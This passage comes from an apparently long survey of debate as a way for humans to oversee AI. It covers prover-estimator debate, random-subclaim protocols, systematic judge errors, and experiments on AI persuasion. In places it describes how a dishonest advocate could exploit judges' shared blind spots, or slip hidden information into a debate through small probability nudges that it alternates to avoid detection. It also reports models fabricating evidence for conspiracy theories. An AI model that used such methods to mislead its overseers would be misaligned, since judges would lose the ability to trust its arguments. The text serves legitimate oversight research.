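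They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would have exposed any fatal flaw. That requires the argument to be either short or robust enough that only many flaws would make it fail. This restriction greatly weakens the theorem about PSPACE. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, whose yes answers have proofs short enough for her to check using random choices.

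Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because the proposer has to write out its whole argument. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can check may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

### Making the opponent bet

The sentence "there is an error somewhere" tells the judge nothing, because it costs the opponent nothing and the opponent would say it in every debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make the opponent's doubts informative by having it state probabilities and lose reward if they are wrong. They compare it to a code reviewer who can't find a bug but knows where bugs are likely, and asks for tests there. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, does the doubting:

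1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. It also breaks the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance that several are false together.
4. A computer draws a random set of answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the original question.
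5. The prover picks a subclaim where it thinks the estimator is wrong, and the two models repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, a human judge decides the last one.

The prover's reward in each round is:

reward = stake × direction × (implied answer − estimate)

The implied answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The direction is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the implied answer. The prover also receives a small starting reward if a random answer drawn using the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

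An estimator that contradicts itself therefore loses between rounds, and one that is consistently wrong loses at the end. For example, in a debate that divides the question into subclaims only once, the starting reward is 1/16, and the stake is 1/4 when the computer compares the estimates and 1 when the human judge decides.

Suppose the prover claims that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. An honest estimator agrees, and the prover receives 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest estimator might call the claim certainly false. To be consistent, it must also hold that at least 10 of the 40 supporting studies do not support the drug, so it must give at least one of them a probability of 75% or less of doing so. The prover picks that study and says the probability is too low. The human judge confirms that the study supports the drug, and the prover gains at least 0.25.

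Suppose the prover defends a false claim with a 100-step argument, and neither side can tell which step is false. The estimator rates the claim false but gives each step a 99% chance of being right. The prover can challenge any step's 99% as too low. It gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is right and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. It would have scored 0.0625 by admitting that the claim was false, so the estimator defeats the argument without finding the false step.

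The same tactic can defeat a true claim. If all 100 steps are right, a dishonest estimator can still insist that one of them is false. The judge confirms whichever step the prover picks, but the prover gains only 0.01, less than it would gain by agreeing with the estimator that the claim is false.

The drug claim survives this tactic because it doesn't depend heavily on any one study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number, ρ. A way of dividing a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. ρ is 4 for the 40 studies out of 60, and 100 for an argument with 100 steps that must all hold. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round so that an honest prover's eventual gain outweighs its earlier losses. The example uses stakes based on a ρ of 4, which is enough for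 the drug claim but not for the 100-step argument.

Higher stakes for later rounds could protect the longer argument, but they would shrink the reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover. That reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of times the debate divides a claim. With three divisions, it is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but one hundred-millionth if ρ is 100. Random variation in the rewards would swamp such a small amount, so the prover could hardly learn from it.

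Prover-estimator debate therefore still discards true claims if the prover can find only delicate arguments for them, though it doesn't need stability to reject false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. They suggest that a computer could check mathematical proofs separately.

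They prove that for any prover, some estimator can keep it from gaining by lying, without using much more computation than the prover. The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that this prover cannot tell them from the truth. But the proof builds the estimator with a procedure that uses the true answers, which nobody could do in practice, so training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The bound on its computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The estimators in the examples above need much less computation only because the right probabilities are obvious.

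The guarantee also depends on the order in which the models adapt. It applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover could still do well with a false answer to some of them. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors have since corrected.

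### Picking subclaims at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of claims, in which no one has to estimate probabilities. The prover divides its claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If the opponent can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with odds set by how the subclaims combine, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A human judge decides the last subclaim.

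If the prover says that 40 of 60 studies support the drug, the opponent picks one of the 40 to challenge. If most of the studies do not support it, at least 10 of the 40 claims must be false, so the opponent has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. Suppose each claim about a study rests on 60 smaller claims of the same kind, and each of those on 60 more. There are then 216,000 claims at the lowest level, and a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer. If the judge holds 191 debates and accepts the claim only if the prover wins them all, the debates will expose a false answer at least 95% of the time, with 191 human judgements instead of 216,000.

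If the prover says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one mistake among the 50 would overturn its conclusion. The opponent can point this out and win, even if the prover is right.

In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that each does best by being honest whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. The opponent doesn't need to adapt to a particular prover or know which subclaims are false. In the debate about crash logs, the judge had to estimate how good the opponent was at finding errors. Here she only needs to know that it picked subclaims with the right probabilities, and in principle she could pick them herself.

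Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for a given argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. Any such protocol needs a number of human judgements at least proportional to ρ^d. They point out that all earlier theory about debate treats human judgement this way, so further progress would require a different assumption.

### Mistakes that an advocate can predict

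An honest prover wins all 191 debates only if the human judges make no mistakes. If they wrongly reject a random 1% of true claims, the prover wins every debate only 15% of the time. Asking three people about each claim and following the majority would raise this to 94% if they make their mistakes independently, but it would not correct a mistake that everyone makes.

Suppose the debate about uploaded files ends with the right question, which is whether a name of 255 characters always fits into 255 bytes. If nearly all developers believe that it does, and the judges can't run the program, the judges will answer wrongly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the general point that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it.

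High average accuracy gives little protection against this. If people are wrong about 1% of questions and an argument contains 1,000 final questions, there is a 99.996% chance that they are wrong about at least one. A dishonest opponent needs only one such error, as with the misread crash log. Random selection stops the opponent from steering the debate to that question, but the prover still chooses how to divide its claim and can build its argument from things people wrongly believe.

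The theorems define the right answer in terms of what the human judges say. If the judges share a false belief, the theorems therefore guarantee only that the winning answer agrees with that belief.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests giving the opponent a limited right to overrule the human judges. The proposal assumes that the judges are wrong about at most 1% of questions, though nobody knows which. The opponent first commits to a rule that picks out the questions it thinks the judges get wrong, up to 1% of all questions. If the debate reaches one of these questions, the opponent can replace the judges' answer with any answer it likes. When both advocates have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only if it has an argument that would still hold if any 1% of the judges' answers were wrong.

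The opponent could not write out its rule for every possible question, so the protocol saves a copy of the opponent at the start and asks the copy about each question that comes up. It also tests the copy on random questions to check that the copy does not overrule too many of them.

It is harder to say which questions the 1% error rate should be measured over. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally face, but advocates trained to win could concentrate on that 1%, and judges would then be wrong about almost every question in a debate. Developers could instead measure the error rate over the questions that arise in debates, which they can observe, but they would have less reason to assume that people answer 99% of those correctly.

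A reader of Irving's post pointed out that the questions relevant to one claim are a tiny fraction of all questions. If the opponent chooses its rule after seeing the claim, it could overrule every answer about a particular patch and still stay well within its 1%. The proposer would then lose even if the patch were safe. The discussion also covered how to measure the error rate on questions whose true answers nobody knows. In reply, one person suggested spending more time and expertise on some of them to get more accurate answers. They also suggested raising the opponent's allowance until debate stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, which would base the limit on usefulness instead of safety.

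People may also find it hard to anticipate which of an AI system's mistakes matter. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that AI systems can solve expert-level problems but fail in unintuitive ways. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge's record of catching people's mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how well she will judge a trained advocate's arguments.

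Judges can also make mistakes when they combine answers that are individually correct. Suppose the 40 studies that support the drug all use the same faulty data. A judge who examines one study at a time may find each analysis sound, and the protocol will then count 40 separate sources of evidence when there is only one. The post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this problem of combining correlated evidence as a reason existing debate protocols may not work.

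### Judges with different blind spots

If judges make different mistakes, a jury can protect against errors that would deceive any one of them. Suppose each of five judges is wrong about 10% of questions, and the majority decides. If all five have the same blind spots, the jury is also wrong about 10% of questions. If they make their mistakes independently, it is wrong about only 0.86%. An advocate who wants to exploit the jury has to find a question that at least three of the five get wrong:

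| Questions the advocate can choose from | Chance that it can deceive a jury with identical blind spots | Chance that it can deceive a jury with independent blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.86% |
| 10 | 65% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 58% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.98% |

Diversity helps a great deal if the advocate has few questions to choose from. But with 1,000 questions, it can almost certainly find one that most jurors get wrong, even on the diverse jury. The table assumes that the advocate knows every juror's blind spots, which is easier if it has trained against the same jurors for a long time. Drawing a new jury for each debate would make the advocate's task harder, except where nearly everyone shares the mistake.

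Real juries fall between the two columns, because people with different backgrounds still share some beliefs. Adding more jurors of the same kind does not change the first column. A developer choosing a jury therefore needs to know both how often each member is wrong and how often members are wrong about the same questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with both diverse and homogeneous groups of three to seven judges.

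### Right verdicts and slanted transcripts

Even if judges make no mistakes, a debate may influence their beliefs about questions nobody asked. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. An advocate who also wants to blame poor maintenance can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests neglect. The verdict is right and every statement is true, but the judge also comes to believe that the bridge was neglected, as the advocate intended.

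They illustrate the mechanism with a search that has several right answers. It could also arise with a program that has four faults, where an opponent has to name only one to show that the program is unsafe. Either Anna wrote three of the faults and Ben wrote one, or Ben wrote three and Anna wrote one. If the opponent picks a fault at random, it is three times as likely to be Anna's in the first case as in the second. An opponent that wants to blame Anna will name one of her faults in either case, so its choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of who wrote more faults. A developer who thinks the choice was random will mistakenly give it a ratio of 3.

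The opponent's interest in winning does not protect the judge here, because the proposer gains nothing by correcting her view of Anna. On that question she is effectively in a consultancy, where she hears from only one advisor. She should give full weight to the fault itself but discount what she infers from its selection.

In the version of doubly-efficient debate where the proposer states probabilities, the judge tolerates small errors in them. Holland and colleagues prove that the proposer can therefore shift each probability slightly up if some hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false. If the final answer is not unusually sensitive to the probabilities (a K of 1 in the earlier theorem), shifts of up to 1/2,400 keep the proposer's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself would answer yes.

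Nobody could detect such a nudge in a single round, but information about it accumulates over rounds. The amount of information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, up to a limit, where Δ is the size of the nudge and T is the number of rounds. With nudges of 1/2,500, this bound reaches its limit after about six million rounds. Halving the nudge quadruples that number. The bound applies to what someone could in principle work out from the transcript, and a judge might read the transcript without noticing anything.

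As a partial remedy, the opponent could also challenge the proposer for drifting in one direction over many rounds. The average of many small errors is easier to distinguish from chance than any one of them, so checking four times as many rounds lets the judge detect a nudge half as large. Under this rule, an honest proposer with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that makes large enough nudges wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge has to do more work, and the rule catches only a steady drift, so a proposer could evade it by alternating between upward and downward nudges in a pattern known to the intended reader.

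### From winning debates to a safe system

Developers might one day use debate as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They argue that a model that succeeds in debate is honest, given further assumptions about how developers train and deploy it.

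Obfuscated arguments weaken the inference that a model that succeeds in debate is honest, because a model can also succeed by hiding its errors. Prover-estimator debate supports this inference for claims that have stable arguments. It also lets developers detect when training fails, because the prover's average reward then falls below a known threshold.

Errors that human judges share threaten the same step, but without the same warning. The judges' answers determine the reward, so a prover that exploits a shared error can earn as much as an honest one. Irving notes that the safety-case sketch itself identifies systematic human error as a weak point.

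The assumptions about deployment have to account for any remaining errors. A model that is right about 99.9% of 10,000 patches is wrong about ten of them, and a guarantee about average accuracy doesn't identify them. Ten errors may be acceptable if developers can find and reverse bad patches later, but not if a single bad patch could give an attacker every user's files. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for individual questions, which is more useful in such cases, although it too depends on accurate human judges and stable arguments.

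Holland and colleagues' result concerns the step from honesty to safety. A developer could limit what a debate conveys by restricting access to the transcript or making the advocates report less precise probabilities. Holland and colleagues mention both options, but warn that each needs a separate analysis of how it affects the verdicts' accuracy. Restricting access would also make it harder for outsiders to check how the judge reached her decision.

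## Experiments on people facing a single interested persuader

The economic models assume a judge who correctly accounts for what an advocate wanted and what else it could have said. Experiments suggest that people account for these things somewhat, but usually too little. In recent trials, AI systems have gained more from this shortfall than skilled human persuaders have.

### Silence and disclosed motives

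In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), the economists Jin, Luca and Martin tested the unravelling argument with a laboratory game. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can show it to a receiver or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. If both sides behaved as the argument predicts, silence would always mean the number is 1.

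Actual senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. This benefited them because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 when a sender stays silent. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by hiding it. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so the receivers guess one point too high on average.

The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback about the true numbers. A person supervising an AI system seldom gets such feedback, because she would not need an advocate if she could look up the answer. She could practise on questions whose answers someone already knows, but this helps only if advocates behave the same way on the questions she needs answered.

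Telling the judge about the advocate's motive seems an obvious remedy. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tried it in 2005, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jars more closely sent each of them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The average amounts, to the nearest dollar, were:

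| What earned the adviser more | Adviser's suggestion | Participant's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| A high estimate, without the participant knowing | $20 | $17 |
| A high estimate, with the participant knowing | $24 | $18 |

Participants who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $2 when the adviser had no reason to exaggerate. But the conflicted advice was about $8 higher than an unconflicted adviser's, so the extra $4 discount corrected only half of the bias.

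Disclosure also made the advice worse, because advisers exaggerated more when they knew that participants had been told about their pay. Cain and colleagues suggested that these advisers were compensating for the discount they expected, and that disclosure made them feel freer to exaggerate. Participants who were told about the conflict made less accurate estimates than those who were not. A discount that would have been about right for advice given without disclosure was too small once advisers anticipated it. An AI advocate trained against a sceptical judge could adapt in the same way.

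### How far a conversation moves people

Bayes' rule gives a standard for experiments in which researchers choose the side that an AI system argues. If a listener knows that the researchers chose without regard to the truth, only the quality of the system's case can be evidence, not which side it argues. An unusually strong case should raise her belief in that side, and an unusually weak one should lower it. If her beliefs were well calibrated to start with, these changes should cancel out over many conversations, as they do for Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge.

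People move a long way towards the side an AI system argues for. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. Across conditions, agreement with the model's side rose by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

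Participants who moved towards the chatbot's position did not necessarily reason badly, since doing so is reasonable for someone who thinks the chatbot is disinterested. The trials therefore mostly measure how much people discount arguments when they haven't been warned that the source is trying to persuade them. Researchers can also change the advocate and see whether listeners adjust their response appropriately.

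One such change was a form of best-of-N. The researchers trained a scoring model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. A listener who knew about this search should have given the selected reply less weight than a reply chosen at random. Participants, who did not know, gave it more. The table shows this result alongside three other changes to the model or its instructions:

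| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best-scoring reply (open models) | +2.3 | Down 2.2 points |
| Training on copies of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | Up 4.9 points |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | Down 12.5 points |
| Telling the model to emphasise facts and evidence | +2.3 | From 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |

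Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions for making models persuasive. Telling the model to emphasise facts worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with others. Tailoring arguments to the individual listener increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points.

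The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model may make more false claims when it tries to say a great deal. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the model made about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. Nearly 30% of the 22 were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, which is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. The lower accuracy did not make participants less persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that these combinations moved participants' views by 15.9 points.

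### Speed and quantity

In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included canvassers from a British fundraising firm and four world champion debaters. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the ten policy positions everyone would argue for and research them in advance. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

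| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

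The researchers then tested whether the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, from about 14.

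The positions were no more or less correct than before, but the number of claims depended on how fast the persuader could write. Listeners who do not account for this will mistake a fast writer for one with a strong case.

The participants did not seem to be weighing the facts carefully. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These findings support limiting the length of an advocate's case, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did when they trained critics. However, the experiment changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The unrestricted AI may also have given people more relevant facts, in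 which case they were right to move further.

In the final experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years.

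### What a change of opinion can show

Most of these trials concern policies, for which there are no known correct answers. A participant who comes to support a policy may have learned something important, changed her priorities or believed a falsehood, and the rating scale doesn't distinguish between these. The debaters also chose the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively. If good evidence supported those positions, people who moved towards them may have improved their views.

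Opinion trials can therefore measure how much influence an advocate has, but not whether that influence makes verdicts more accurate. Testing accuracy requires comparing how far the same advocate moves people towards true answers and towards false ones. If an advocate argues for true and false answers equally often, it helps judges on average when it moves them 14 points towards a true answer and 4 points towards a false one, but not when it moves them 14 points either way.

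The trials suggest one reason such a difference might not appear. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on an opponent who can expose the lie. Without an opponent, listeners have to notice falsehoods themselves, and the participants who talked to champions and machines mostly did not.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared AI persuasion for and against conspiracy theories in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for one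 nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

| Model and instructions | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

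Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as effective at arguing for conspiracy theories as against them. Among the newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence, some did better with falsehoods and others with the truth. Participants did not seem to notice the difference. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against, and thought both versions of the model were equally unbiased.

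Arguing for the truth did produce large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. This difference matters if a judge's belief must move far before her verdict changes, but a judge who starts close to 50% can reach the wrong verdict after a much smaller change.

When the standard model was instructed to be accurate, the share of its claims for conspiracy theories that were false fell from 23% to 6%. The instruction also reduced the rise in belief by about two-thirds, but it hardly affected the model's ability to argue against the theories. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all, where belief fell by an average of 14 points. But even when the model argued for the theory as asked,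 it raised belief only 64% as much as it had without the instruction.

That remaining effect shows why a judge cannot rely on checking each statement. The model could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Even in the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations with standard GPT-4o, belief rose by more than 11 points.

A model may also refuse its instructions. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, even though the researchers had told it to and allowed it to lie. It usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three new models complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false. Gemini had the largest share of false claims but raised belief least of the three, which again suggests that lying more does not make a model more convincing. Developers could not count on an advocate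 trained to win to refuse as GPT-5.2 did.

### A quiz with right answers

The closest experiment to judging a consultancy is a quiz. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, asked people ten questions with two possible answers each and paid them for accuracy. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned money for winning them over or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, chance decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. The first three columns of figures show the average percentage of correct answers, and the last is the average of the two before it:

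| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average with a persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

On average, people did not benefit from listening to a persuader who was equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. The gains and losses cancelled exactly when the persuader was human, and the losses exceeded the gains when it was a model, although the difference for Claude is small enough to be due to chance.

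Expressed as odds, the success rate of people working alone was about 2.4 to 1. It rose to 4.7 to 1 when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 1.2 to 1 when it argued for the wrong one. Claude therefore roughly doubled the odds that people would choose whichever answer it defended. As a group, they reacted as if its case had a likelihood ratio of 2. But the side it took carried no information about which answer was right, so a judge who could not tell its good arguments from its bad ones should have used a ratio of 1.

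Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it defended right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it defended wrong ones. If people kept reacting the same way, they would gain from its advice as long as it defended the right answer more than about 55% of the time. This break-even point is about 68% for DeepSeek. If Claude defended the right answer 80% of the time, accuracy would be about 77%, nearly seven points higher than if people ignored it as a biased source. The break-even point is therefore useful for open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer. It would change if the model learned to argue better for wrong answers than for right ones.

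Starting at 70% also gave people more room to get worse than to improve, which Liu and colleagues mention as a possible reason why deception had larger effects than honest persuasion. This does not explain away the average result, because a judge who discounted correctly would not expect to do worse with a persuader than without one, wherever she started.

### Learning whom to distrust

People did become more resistant to Claude during the quiz. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but that lead shrank by about one point per question. The change was mostly desirable, because agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, while agreement with its right answers fell by only 0.4, which could be chance. The pattern was the same for DeepSeek. Human persuaders lost no influence, whether they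 argued for right or wrong answers.

Noticing that a model was arguing for a wrong answer seems to have contributed. Some participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Overall, they agreed with Claude 73% of the time before this first happened and 61% afterwards. Some of this drop could be an artefact, because the period before someone's first confident refusal contains none by definition. But the same flaw would affect the figures for human persuaders, whose influence hardly changed. Liu and colleagues also found that the models' messages contained more repetitive phrases, so people may have grown tired of the style as well as suspicious of the content.

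A judge can learn this way only from questions she knows enough about to notice when the advocate says something false. A developer who understands part of a program, for example, might catch a false statement about that part and trust the model less about the rest.

Labelling messages as AI-generated is another way to make a judge more wary, but the evidence that it works is weak. Hackenburg and colleagues report that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in Hebrew by Havin and colleagues, in which models were as persuasive as people even though participants knew they were talking to a machine. They also cite earlier work by Shi and colleagues suggesting that people's beliefs about whether they are talking to a bot can affect the outcome.

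Such a label does little to help the judge discount the right claims, because a disinterested AI reviewer and an AI opponent rewarded for rejections would both carry it. She would learn more from a label that stated the model's reward and how many drafts it had discarded. Participants in the AI trials did not have this information. Those in the quiz knew only that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and those in the conspiracy trials learned only afterwards that a model had misled them. The coin experiment suggests that even when a persuader's motive is clearly disclosed, people may discount the claims too little and the persuader may exaggerate more.

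General distrust has the opposite fault, because it applies to true and false claims alike. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI less changed their beliefs less in both directions, which makes them harder to deceive but also harder to correct. If the participants in the quiz had halved their response to Claude, they would have avoided half the damage from its wrong answers but lost half the benefit of its right ones.

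A specific correction worked much better. After each conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The correction combined a warning about the source with evidence about the claims, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The correction also went unanswered, whereas in a debate the first advocate could reply.

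People may be more careful about what they do with a new belief than about adopting it. In the last conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the model had argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When it had argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and those increases could be due to chance. The participants did not publish anything, but a judge who has to defend her verdict publicly might likewise be more cautious than one who only reports a belief. The charity experiment suggests a limit to this caution, because participants gave away real money.

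### Outside paid experiments

There is much less evidence about AI persuasion in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but these reports do not show how many people the conversations persuade. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. After protests about the lack of consent, the team decided not to publish its results.

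There are reasons to expect smaller effects outside the experiments. Participants were paid to talk for around ten minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to discuss politics with a machine for that long. Effects also fade. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the trials against human experts, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

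These limits are less reassuring for someone judging an AI system's work. Her job is to read the whole argument, however long, so she cannot stop when she loses interest, as a voter might. She also usually gives her verdict straight after reading, when the advocate's influence is greatest. She could wait before deciding, but she might forget the good arguments as well as the bad ones.

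## Experiments with people judging debates

The lone persuaders in the quiz did not make people more accurate on average. An opponent should help if it can expose what a dishonest persuader says or hides. Researchers tested this idea on court procedures before anyone applied it to AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) staged disputes in which one party knew facts that would hurt its own case. Either the parties questioned each other (the adversarial procedure) or the judge asked the questions (the inquisitorial one). The inquisitorial procedure revealed more of the truth when nobody else knew of the hidden facts, and the adversarial procedure did better when the opposing party had a clue to them. The value of an opponent depended on what it knew, as in the debate about crash logs.

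### Debates about a text the judge has not read

The early studies of debate as a way of supervising AI used human debaters, and the first two found no benefit. In 2022 Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and then a two-turn follow-up. People who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole text, then chose between the answers. They did about as well without the arguments as with them, and adding a round of counterarguments in the follow-up made no difference. In the first study, passages that a person had picked from the text did improve accuracy, but the advocates' explanations of the evidence did not.

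A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result with similar questions. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Khan and colleagues later found that debates between language models about a hidden text also help human judges.

Several differences might explain the change. The judges in the 2023 experiment saw none of the text except the short quotations the debaters revealed, so the debaters had more to tell them. The exchanges were also longer, the judges could ask questions, and the debaters were more skilled. But Parrish and colleagues compared debate with giving judges no arguments, whereas Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, which debate could beat without helping people more than the quotations alone would.

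Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates to mistakes by the honest debater. They expected such mistakes to become rarer as debaters improve.

### Claims on which judges already have a view

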